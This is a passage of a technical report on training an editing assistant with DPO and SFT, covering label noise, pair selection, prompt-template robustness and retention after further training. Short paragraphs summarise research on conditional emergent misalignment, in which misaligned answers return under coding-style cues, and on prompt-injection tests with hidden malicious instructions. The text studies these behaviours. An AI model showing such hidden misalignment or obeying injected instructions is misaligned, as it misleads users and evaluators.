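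Instruction-following hardly changed with either. On a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts, every combination made it worse. Low-quality chosen responses lowered it most, from 74.3 to 66.5 on IFEval. A developer who pairs gardening advice with hasty rewrites could therefore make the assistant worse at following instructions.

Pan and colleagues also give a formula for the result of perfect training. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the final model is

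$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training makes a response more likely if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Suppose the chosen responses are rewrites and the rejected ones give gardening advice. Advice almost never appears among the chosen responses, so training makes it less likely whether the rejected advice is good or bad. But which rewrites become more likely depends on the chosen set. If half of the chosen rewrites leave out a detail, such as daily watering, the model will learn to leave it out too.

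### The source of the rejected response

ACT's gain from rejecting the model's own mistakes does not necessarily conflict with this, because Pan and colleagues varied how good the rejected response was, while the ACT researchers varied whether the model was likely to write it. Pan and colleagues also tested where the rejected response came from. Making 10% of the data on-policy, with rejected responses sampled from the model, raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. That is more than the whole effect of the rejected response's quality in the table. With low-quality chosen responses, the same change added only 1.9 points.

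Another of their results points the other way. If the chosen responses are fixed and every rejected response is a fresh sample from the current model, DPO with a small β is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses, plus a mild penalty for leaving the reference model. The reason is that all margins are close to zero early on, so every pair has about the same weight, and the average push on the rejected responses cancels out:

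$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

In their experiments, SFT on the best responses reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval and this form of DPO reached 37.6%.

The cancellation depends on rejecting every sample, including the good ones. ACT sorts its samples first, so it doesn't reject the good ones. In the earlier example with two possible responses, let $P$ be the probability of a rewrite and $s$ its log odds. The chosen rewrite raises $\log P$, which pushes $s$ up with strength $1 - P$. The rejected answer lowers $\log(1 - P)$, which pushes $s$ up with strength $P$. When the assistant rewrites 2% of the time, 98% of the push comes from the chosen rewrite, but when it rewrites 90% of the time, 90% comes from the rejected answer.

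So the chosen response should matter most at the start of training, and the rejected one when only a few unwanted answers persist. This fits the earlier advice to try SFT first. But the argument is simplified, and no experiment here has tracked how much each response contributes during training.

### Useful and incidental differences

A rewrite and an answer perform different tasks, but they may also differ in length, tone and punctuation. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) studied how such incidental differences arise. They trained small chat models on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts with responses from different sources. These are the AlpacaEval results for Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 14.2% before training.

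| Source of the two responses | How the chosen one was picked | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Reward model | 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 20.0 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Always Gemma's, as the stronger model | 10.3 |

Always choosing the stronger model's response left Llama worse than before training. Gemma's responses had a consistent style, including more emojis, and the trained model adopted it. The comparison between sources is not quite even, because the reward model chose from five samples when both responses came from one model but only two when they came from different models. However, the last two rows use the same responses and differ only in the labels.

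An editing dataset that pairs an editor's rewrites with the assistant's answers has the same structure as the last row. The editor's habits would distinguish the chosen text from the rejected text in every pair. Using rewrites that the assistant produces under a stronger prompt would avoid this, if they are good enough.

Huang and Goyal's measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), divides the useful difference between two responses by their total difference:

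$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $r$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The edit distance $e$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between the responses' log probabilities under the reference model.

In the basil pair from the first section, the rewrite has 17 words, the gardening advice has 22, and they are 21 edits apart, counting words instead of tokens. If a reward model trained to recognise rewrites gives a margin of 2 and the log probabilities differ by 10, the DCRM is 0.381/32, or 0.012. The rejected response could instead be "The leaves on your basil plant are turning yellow because you water it every day", which still answers the question but is only seven edits from the rewrite. With the same reward margin and a log-probability difference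 of 7, the DCRM rises to 0.381/15, or 0.025. The two responses now have similar lengths and share most of their words, so the change of task accounts for more of the difference between them.

The result depends on the reward model. One that measures general helpfulness might score the gardening advice higher than the rewrite, which would make $r$ and the DCRM negative. If the reward model only detects whether a response is a rewrite, $r$ will be about the same for every rewrite–answer pair, and ranking by DCRM will favour the pairs whose two responses are most alike.

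Across the models Huang and Goyal trained, average DCRM correlated moderately (0.59) with improvement on AlpacaEval, more strongly than any of its three parts did. They then used DCRM to re-pair each model's existing responses, which raised Llama-3.2-1B from 22.8% to 24.8%. Llama-2-7B stayed at 22.4%, perhaps because its responses were already much alike. When they ignored the reward margin and paired responses only by similarity, Llama-2-7B reached only 14.8%.

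DCRM and CHES, Razin and colleagues' similarity score, are in some tension because a close pair can have a high DCRM. The two can agree when the texts share words but the model represents them differently, as it might for a question and a statement about the same basil plant. Edit distance did not predict likelihood displacement, so similar wording alone need not be a problem. A developer who builds close pairs should still log the chosen response's probability during training and check that it doesn't collapse.

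Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three main differences between the responses in 200 pairs from each dataset. Only 36–45% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality, such as truthfulness. For the dataset they examined most closely, the model's outputs before and after training differed in a similar mix of ways, so the model had learned the incidental differences along with the useful ones.

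### Prompts that divide the model's responses

Some prompts give DPO more to learn from than others. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several responses to a prompt and estimate, for every two of them, the probability that one beats the other. Preference variance is the variance of those probabilities:

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \text{Var}_{y_i, y_j \sim \pi}\left[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)\right]$$

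It is zero if all responses are equally good, and it approaches its maximum of 0.25 if nearly every comparison has a clear winner. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the size of a prompt's gradient:

$$\lVert \nabla L_{\text{DPO}}(x) \rVert \le C \cdot \text{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on β, the length of the responses and how sensitive the model's scores are to its parameters. Low variance therefore means small updates. High variance only permits large ones, and the cube root makes the limit loose, since an eightfold drop in variance merely halves it.

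The theorem has a problem at the first training step. It takes $r$ from the model in training, whose margins all start at zero, so the variance is zero and the bound would rule out any update. But DPO does update the model on labelled pairs at that step. In practice, Guo and colleagues compute the variance with a separate reward model, and a second theorem adds error terms for the mismatch between the two models. They infer from the success of their experiments that these errors are small enough, so the experiments are the main reason to use the method.

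One study compared training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval win rate was 36.2% for the highest-variance half, 34.8% for the lowest and 34.9% for the random half. The gains were larger on real conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, where Mistral-7B reached 32.5% with the highest-variance half and 29.1% with a random half. Selecting by variance also beat selecting by the largest reward gap, even when the reward model had only 1 billion parameters.

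In the most striking test, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full set. Without the correction, the lead was narrower, at 37.0% against a peak of 36.5%. The test did not include a random 10% of prompts for comparison, so part of the gain could come from training on less data. The top 10% is also about 6,000 prompts, which is still a lot for a small preference dataset.

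Selecting prompts for high preference variance could discard those that most need correcting, where the assistant almost always answers a prompt it should rewrite. Suppose the reward model strongly prefers any rewrite to any answer and rates responses of the same kind equally. If the assistant rewrites a share $P$ of the time, the preference variance is $P(1-P)/2$, which is 0.125 when it rewrites half the time and 0.0098 when it rewrites 2% of the time. At the 2% rate, if we draw five samples per prompt, as Guo and colleagues did, there is a 90% chance that all five are answers and the estimated variance is zero.

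When a prompt's samples have high variance, the assistant sometimes answers and sometimes rewrites. Such prompts are good sources of on-policy pairs because the samples already include both responses. When every sample is an answer, the low variance shows only that sampling won't supply a rewrite. Those prompts should stay in the dataset with a rewrite from another source, especially if they share a feature that the high-variance prompts lack, such as several questions in one email.

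### Marking where the new behaviour should stop

A preference set that only rewards rewriting does not teach the assistant to answer a question when it should. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured this kind of overshoot in a different behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. A simulated user then spent three turns arguing for a wrong option if the model had answered correctly, or for the right option if it had not. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

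On safety questions, the untrained model accepted 71.7% of valid corrections but also abandoned 94.2% of its right answers when misled. Tan and colleagues built two preference sets to fix this. The resist-only set rewarded correct initial answers and refusals to be misled. The balanced set added pairs that rewarded accepting a valid correction. They trained the model on 20% to 100% of each set, using LoRA and β = 0.1. The table gives the results on safety questions.

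| Share of the set | Resist-only pairs | Right answers abandoned | Corrections accepted | Balanced pairs | Right answers abandoned | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5,404 | 13.6% | 64.8% | 10,234 | 24.6% | 86.4% |
| 40% | 10,764 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 20,382 | 18.9% | 80.1% |
| 60% | 16,124 | 1.3% | 3.8% | 30,530 | 15.5% | 70.2% |
| 80% | 21,441 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 40,635 | 14.9% | 70.7% |
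| 100% | 25,610 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 48,332 | 14.0% | 70.3% |

With the resist-only set, acceptance of corrections collapsed between 20% and 40% of the data. Resistance improved steadily, so an evaluator who measured only resistance would have missed the collapse. The model had learned to keep its answer whatever the user said, because the pairs did not distinguish misleading arguments from valid ones. The balanced set, which contained just as many resistance pairs, prevented the collapse.

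However, the model trained on the full balanced set still abandoned 73.5% of its right answers on knowledge questions, compared with 6.6% for the model trained on the full resist-only set. On the same questions, the model from the smallest resist-only run did slightly better than the full balanced model on both measures. It abandoned 72.1% of its right answers and accepted 92.3% of corrections, while the balanced model accepted 89.4%. So a short one-sided run can produce reasonable behaviour, but to know when to stop it, a developer has to measure both the behaviour that should change and the behaviour that should survive.

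These sets are far larger than the ones this report mainly covers, but a much smaller set can also overshoot, as a working system described later did after training on 721 pairs. For the editing assistant, the missing pairs are easy to write. If the same model also answers customers, some prompts should contain the basil question without the editing instruction, with the gardening advice as the chosen response and the rewrite as the rejected one. In other prompts, a user could ask why the assistant changed "leafs" to "leaves", which calls for an explanation. Adding these to the one-sided pairs trains the model to base its choice of response on the instruction, not just on the presence of a question.

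No experiment above shows what share of a small dataset these pairs should make up. Tan and colleagues used nearly equal numbers of pairs for the two behaviours because both needed training. An assistant that already answers ordinary questions well may need only enough of these pairs to keep doing so.

### Learning curves

*Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (Bernardelle and Demartini, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the effect of data volume. It combined three public datasets into 67,248 training pairs and used DPO to train a version of Mistral-7B on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of them, with three random seeds. A judge compared each trained model with the starting model. More data generally helped, but performance dipped at 60% before recovering, and one seed's results followed a different pattern from the other two. At its peak, the trained model's share of wins exceeded the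 starting model's by 19 percentage points.

When the datasets were used separately, the smallest, with 6,048 conversational pairs, gave a peak improvement of 7.5 points, close to the 8.3 points from a dataset of 50,880 pairs. The kind of data evidently mattered a good deal, but a judge's verdicts on general quality are too noisy to show where a particular habit changes.

Tan and colleagues' newer curve is more informative because it follows two specific behaviours, which respond at different rates. But in both studies, each run made the same number of passes over its data, so a larger subset also meant more training steps. In Tan and colleagues' setup, 5,404 pairs took about 680 updates and 25,610 took about 3,200. These curves therefore can't show whether the collapse came from seeing more pairs or from training longer. Training on the small subset for 3,200 updates would separate the two.

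A set can also be less varied than its number of pairs suggests. Tan and colleagues drew their 5,404 pairs from only 236 questions, with different arguments and several turns for each. Those pairs were enough to change the model's behaviour on new questions, but the repeated prompts in the GPT-2 experiment were not. Both curves for the combined data start above 5,000 pairs, so ACT's results with 50 to 250 conversations remain the closest thing to a learning curve for a small set.

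### Wrong labels

A wrong label swaps the chosen and rejected responses, so that training pushes the model back towards answering. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong and training moves the margin $m$ equally on every prompt. The average loss is then

$$L(m) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = \log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. Beyond that point, the wrong pairs pull harder than the right ones. The table applies this to an assistant that starts out rewriting 2% of the time.

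| | 5 wrong among 50 | 5 wrong among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong labels | 10% | 0.1% |
| Margin with the lowest loss | 2.20 | 6.91 |
| Rise in the odds of a rewrite at β = 1 | 9-fold | 999-fold |
| Final share of rewrites at β = 1 | 15.5% | 95.3% |

At β = 1, five mistakes in the small set are enough to make the correction fail. At β = 0.1, the ceiling on the odds hardly matters, because they could rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, or 3.5 billion, but the mistakes still slow training. At a margin of 0.61, where rewrites reach 90%, the five wrong pairs cancel about 20% of the gradient from the other 45, compared with 0.2% in the large set.

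A real model may also memorise the wrong pairs instead of averaging them with the rest, especially over many passes. Mistakes may also cluster in one kind of input. If all five wrong labels belong to long emails, and the small set has only six long emails, most of the pairs for long emails will mark the wrong response as chosen.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a method called DPO-PRO for labels that are uncertain. In place of a yes-or-no label, it uses $q$, an estimate of the probability that one response is better, which might come from several people's votes or from repeated queries to a judge model. During training, DPO-PRO shifts $q$ against whichever response the model currently favours, by up to

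$$\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

where ρ sets how much the method distrusts the labels. If judges prefer a response by six votes to four and ρ = 0.1, the shift is 0.155. When the model favours that response, the software treats the probability as 0.445 and trains it slightly the other way. When the model favours the other response, the probability becomes 0.755. The pair thus holds the margin near zero. At $q = 0.95$ the shift is only 0.07, and at $q = 1$ it vanishes, so with plain yes-or-no labels DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO.

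DPO-PRO, a method from Kim and colleagues, had mixed results against DPO. They trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback with simulated label flips and measured how often a reward model preferred its output to the dataset's chosen response. With 60% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO's best setting won 24.1% of comparisons and DPO won 21.8%. With 30% flipped, DPO was slightly ahead, at 28.2% to 27.8%, although Kim and colleagues write that their method leads at every noise level on this kind of measure. In a second task, designing reward functions for a maternal health programme, DPO-PRO had a win rate of 63.9% to DPO's 45.0% with 30% of labels flipped, but 35.3% to DPO's 55.0% with none flipped.

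An editing set should have few uncertain labels, because most responses clearly either rewrite the question or answer it. The exceptions will be responses that do both or that turn the question into a statement. In a set of 50 pairs, finding and fixing these pairs helps more than changing the loss. Kim and colleagues queried their judge ten times per pair to estimate $q$, and a developer could use the same procedure to find the pairs a person should reread.

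## Tests under changed prompts

Most of the redirected models described so far were tested on prompts similar to their training prompts. The ACT models, for instance, answered new questions from their training datasets. Users' prompts are less predictable, and developers often revise an instruction after launch.

A correction could fade under a new prompt. In the earlier example, the correction raised the share of questions the assistant rewrites from 2% to 90%, a 441-fold increase in the odds. If only half of that rise in log odds carries over to a prompt that partly resembles the training prompts, the odds grow 21-fold and the assistant rewrites 30% of questions.

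### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example for the editing assistant |
|---|---|
| Rewording | The instruction becomes "Make this question easier to understand" |
| Template or system prompt | The question arrives in a JSON field instead of after the label "Question:" |
| Subject or language | The user asks about tax, or writes in Spanish |
| Added instructions or turns | The prompt also sets a 20-word limit, or the question follows ten turns of ordinary chat |

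A template is the fixed text around the user's input, such as labels and separators. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. An evaluator should change one thing at a time, because different failures have different remedies. For example, a developer can keep the old template if the assistant fails only when the question arrives as JSON, but can't control what users ask about or how many turns of chat come before a question.

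Tests often leave out one of these changes, and the omission goes unreported. For example, the test that gave a 60% success rate for pirate speech changed the subject of the prompts but not the template, since every prompt contained the same role-play line.

### Designing the test

In an invented example, an evaluator puts the same 200 questions through five templates, and the assistant rewrites 96%, 94%, 91%, 60% and 35% of them. The average, 75%, is not close to the rate for any template, and it hides the worst case, in which the assistant does the wrong task for 65% of the questions. The evaluator should report all five rates, both before and after preference training.

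The evaluator now has 1,000 outputs. If they were independent, the margin of error on the average would be about 3 points. But all 200 outputs from one template share whatever that template does to the model. With $T$ templates and $n$ questions in each, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Tn}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between the templates' true success rates and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single outcomes within a template. More questions shrink only the second term. If we treat the five templates as a random sample of those the assistant will meet, the margin of error is about 33 points. An evaluator who instead ran 1,000 questions through the first template would report 96%, give or take 1 point, and never see the 35%. Farajidizaji and Raina's three wordings showed how far a single wording can move a result.

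A developer should keep some templates out of training entirely and test on them. Holding out random prompts isn't enough, because the model will have seen their templates with other questions.

Average scores by template don't show which examples each template fails on. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis covering four models, found that one template was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. A template with a 94% success rate may therefore fail on different questions from one with 91%, and an evaluator can see this only by running the same questions through both.

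*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this directly with reliable@k, which counts a success only if the model passes all $k$ versions of a prompt. The benchmark has 541 items with ten versions each, some reworded, some with an extra constraint and some with a changed requirement, such as a different word limit. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 score was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. Ten independent attempts at 95.9% would all succeed only 66% of the time, so its failures must cluster in certain items. In the invented example, reliable@5 can be no higher than 35%, the pass rate of the weakest template.

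Dong and colleagues also compared ways to raise reliability and found that sampling several responses in parallel and rejecting the bad ones worked best. An editing assistant could do the same with the classifier that sorted its training samples, though every request would take more computation.

### A prompt sensitivity index

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure sensitivity without a judge. They take $N$ prompts with the same intent, $x_1$ to $x_N$, collect the model's response to each, $y_1$ to $y_N$, and compute

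$$\psi = \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\left|\log \pi(y_j \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in $y_j$ and the mean covers every ordered pair of different prompts. Each term is the change in a response's log probability, per token, when one prompt replaces another. POSIX, the prompt sensitivity index, is the average of ψ over many such sets of prompts. A score of zero means that changing the prompt made no difference to the probabilities.

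Suppose the assistant rewrites the basil question under one wording and answers it under another, and each response is 50 times less likely under the other wording. Counting words as tokens, the rewrite has 17 and the advice has 22, so ψ is (3.91/17 + 3.91/22)/2, or 0.20, where 3.91 is the natural log of 50. An assistant that gave the same gardening advice with the same probability under both wordings would score zero, the best possible score. POSIX measures consistency, not correctness, so an evaluator also has to count the rewrites.

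Across eight open models, the kind of prompt change that mattered most depended on the task. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, POSIX on multiple-choice questions was 1.05 when the template changed and 0.13 when the wording did. On open-ended requests, wording mattered more, at 0.41 compared with 0.15 for templates. Rewriting a question is an open-ended task, so the test should probably include more rewordings than template changes.

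The eight models were four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. On open-ended requests, all four tuned versions were more sensitive to rewording than their base models, but none was more sensitive to templates. Tuning can evidently make a model less sensitive to some prompt changes and more sensitive to others.

### The instruction-tuning loss

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, asked whether the SFT loss itself contributes to this. The usual loss ignores the prompt's tokens and gives full weight to the response's. Their version weights the two parts separately. Apart from a normalising factor, it is

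$$L = -\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \log \pi(\text{token}) \; - \; \lambda_r \sum_{\text{response}} \log \pi(\text{token})$$

with each token conditioned on those before it. The usual loss sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. They tried 35 combinations of weights on five models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and three datasets, which made 525 training runs.

They then measured POSIX with variants of 5,000 general requests. The usual loss gave the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. It often left the model more sensitive than before tuning, as with Llama-3-8B on all three datasets, the smallest of which has 1,000 examples. Lower weights on the response tokens consistently reduced sensitivity. The researchers suggest that full weight on the response encourages a model to memorise response patterns. They also found that the usual loss lowered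 the probability the model assigned to the prompts, which they think may hurt its understanding of instructions.

The researchers next ran DPO on all 525 models with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but for these models they report only performance on five general benchmarks. The average score rose for 12 of the 15 conventionally tuned models and fell for three. The largest fall was from 45.5 to 28.9, for Llama-3-8B after SFT on the 1,000-example dataset. The best weighted loss beat the usual one by an average of 6.6% before DPO and 8.0% after it, in relative terms. Those gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks. When they kept the loss weights that had been best before DPO, the gain after DPO was 2.4%.

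The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary SFT can increase prompt sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether DPO raises or lowers it. A higher benchmark average wouldn't show this either, because an average doesn't measure how much scores vary between prompts, as with the 75% average across the five templates.

### How the training prompt limits what carries over

An earlier experiment shows how much can depend on whether the training and test templates match. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems, with and without a system prompt that tells the model to be safe. They then tested each version with and without that prompt. The last column gives the percentage of 400 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's response the worst harmfulness score.

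| Training prompt | Test prompt | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | Plain | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| (before fine-tuning) | With safety prompt | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| Plain | With safety prompt | 30.0 | 1.1 |
| With safety prompt | Plain | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With safety prompt | With safety prompt | 33.5 | 18.1 |

The safety prompt lost much of its effect when it was present during training. When Lyu and colleagues added it only at test time, the model kept most of its gain in mathematics and showed hardly any of the harm. Fine-tuning had changed two behaviours that carried over to a new prompt to different degrees. Skill doesn't always carry over, though. A model trained with another chat template and tested with the plain one scored 15.6%, below its score before fine-tuning.

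Inoculation prompting uses this effect on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary SFT, the model also used Spanish and capitals in general chat. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt during training and removed it for the test, the model replied to general chat in English, still often in capitals. When they trained with a prompt about capitals instead, it learned to reply in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

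Their explanation is that the system prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, which fits the earlier formula for how updates spread. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, little gap remains between prediction and reference, so training should do less to change the model's general behaviour. Consistent with this, a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that a prompt works better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training.

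A developer whose editing data includes some answered questions could mark those examples with an instruction to answer. But if every preference pair carries a long instruction that already produces rewrites, a similar effect might mean that training does little to produce rewrites under a shorter instruction that doesn't already elicit them. The inoculation experiments used SFT, so this is a guess about DPO, but it is easy to check by testing the trained model with the short instruction.

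Suppressed behaviour can also return when the prompt changes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that had developed emergent misalignment from learning to write insecure code. They tried to correct GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with SFT on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. Models could then pass the standard test questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the coding data. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar result. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string.

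This is the closest evidence on whether a second stage of training removes a fault or confines it to certain prompts, although the second stage was SFT and the fault was broader than doing the wrong task. It suggests that if the assistant picked up its habit of answering from a set of customer emails, some test questions should have the same greeting and layout as those emails, because the old behaviour is most likely to survive on such prompts.

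It is hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it will bring a behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that a system prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the behaviour back even when it meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity between the model's internal states under two prompts predicts whether the behaviour returns better than similarity between the prompts' text. This result is a correlation found for two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the behaviour by giving clean training examples many different system prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant statements and direct negations of the inoculation prompt.

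### Training on varied prompts

Varied prompts also help in ordinary SFT. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and Zhang (2025) found that models trained with diverse prompts performed strongly on unseen versions of the instructions without getting worse on the original ones. They argue that SFT's reputation for memorising is due in large part to uniform training prompts.

Sadrieh found that when a model trained on several phrasings of each prompt, at least two of the phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of its parameters. Simply averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. Two methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variance per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. However, simply adding phrasings to the data gave the best average accuracy, and is a sensible starting point for a developer with a few hundred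 examples.

Training on a single template is sometimes enough for a behaviour to hold when the prompt changes. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), 12 models learned from one template to produce random numbers with a distribution given in the prompt. The researchers then reworded the test prompt, put an irrelevant sentence about the weather in front of it and restated the distribution as JSON. For every model, the worst result after fine-tuning was better than the best result before it. The smallest models had the most trouble with JSON. The editing assistant may need more varied training prompts than this result suggests, because few prompts for a random number could be mistaken for a different task, while any question can be taken as a request for an answer.

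### SFT and DPO compared

The closest direct comparison of SFT and DPO under changed prompts is *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* by Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025). They wanted models to obey a system prompt even when the user's message conflicts with it. They collected 1,850 system prompts from real chat assistants for training and kept another 14 for testing. Some test conversations contained 5 to 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, which might distract the model from its own task.

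The SFT data had about 151,000 examples, and DPO then added about 30,000 pairs. In a third of those pairs, the rejected response answered the same user but followed a different system prompt, so it was competent but wrong for the context, like gardening advice from an editing assistant. Across several base models, better SFT data improved results modestly, and adding DPO improved them by a large amount on some tests. Mu and colleagues credit the rejected responses, noting that most of the rules they studied have clear right and wrong outcomes.

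This favours preference pairs for wrong-task faults, but the comparison is uneven because the DPO models had extra data and training, and no model received the same amount of further SFT on the chosen responses. DPO may also have reduced task completion. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, it cut successful attacks from 0.9% to zero, but the share of users' tasks completed fell from 31.8% to 28.2%, a change within the margin of error. The fine-tuned models still had trouble with long conversations. Unrelated examples distracted them more when spread over several turns than when put in one message, and the effect grew with the number of turns.

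*Metis-SPECS* (2025) compares SFT and DPO using equal amounts of data in models that handle images and text. SFT learned the required answer format faster. DPO did better when the test required a different format, and DPO with an added SFT loss did best. This comparison is cleaner, although learning a format is easier than learning which task to do.

*From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) trained models to predict whether a user would play or skip a recommended item. After SFT on examples with written reasoning, a model did 15.8% worse than an untrained one when the test prompt didn't ask for reasoning. A model trained with the simple prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning, handled the reverse change. With the simple prompt, DPO improved on the untrained model by 28.4%, compared with 12.2% for SFT. Both figures come from tests that used the same prompt as training, so they show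 that DPO learned the task better, but not whether it is robust to changed prompts.

DPO can also make a model less responsive to instructions. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used pairs that rewarded longer responses, partly to repair reasoning that SFT had damaged. One of the resulting models then ignored a system prompt that asked for only the letter of the right option. On a set of 84 questions about Hong Kong law, 29 responses didn't begin with a letter, and the score fell from 89.3% to 77.4%. An editing assistant could similarly ignore a user's word limit if the chosen rewrites in its training pairs were usually the longer ones.

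No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare SFT and DPO on a few hundred pairs using test prompts that differ from the training prompts. The experiment would take little compute. A developer could train one copy of the assistant with SFT on the chosen rewrites alone and another with DPO on the full pairs, match the amount of training, and count how often each produces a rewrite under prompt templates that neither has seen.

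## Tests after further training, and measurements inside the model

Unlike a change of prompt, further training changes the model's parameters. If the editing assistant's developers later teach it a new house style, the updates may alter the parameters that produce the correction. Retention is how much of a trained behaviour remains after further training. Most of the evidence on retention concerns general preferences such as helpfulness, because few researchers have measured a corrected task behaviour again after another round of training.

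### Two rounds of preference training

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice in a row, with a different objective each time, and measured how the second round affected performance on the first objective. They took two objectives from each of four public datasets and trained in both orders. Each round was one pass through the preference pairs, using LoRA and β = 0.3, and the model from the first round became the reference model for the second. They measured all test margins against the original Llama, so the figures before and after the second round are comparable.

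The table shows the average margin for the objective trained first, and the share of its test pairs with a positive margin, before and after the second round.

| Dataset | Order of training | Margin | Pairs with a positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
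| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

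On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations from Anthropic, the harmlessness margin fell by 24% after helpfulness training, and the helpfulness margin fell by 69% after harmlessness training. Part of the earlier preference survived in both orders, even though the two objectives conflicted from the start. Harmlessness training alone had cut the share of positive helpfulness margins to 38.1%, where 50% means no change.

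The behaviour can fall by a larger percentage than the margin does. In the earlier example, where the share of rewrites rose from 2% to 90%, the editing assistant would still rewrite 68% of questions after losing 24% of the rise in log odds, but only 12% after losing 69%.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin rose after helpfulness training. Many of this dataset's harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe response, and Bhandari and colleagues think this strong signal explains why the preference lasted. That is encouraging for the editing assistant, since a rewrite and an answer also differ plainly. But the preference may also have lasted because the two objectives seem compatible. Helpfulness training alone gave 73.5% of the harmlessness pairs a positive margin. On HelpSteer2, verbosity had the larger margin and lost 7% of it, while coherence lost 22%, which gives some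 further support to the idea that strong preferences last better.

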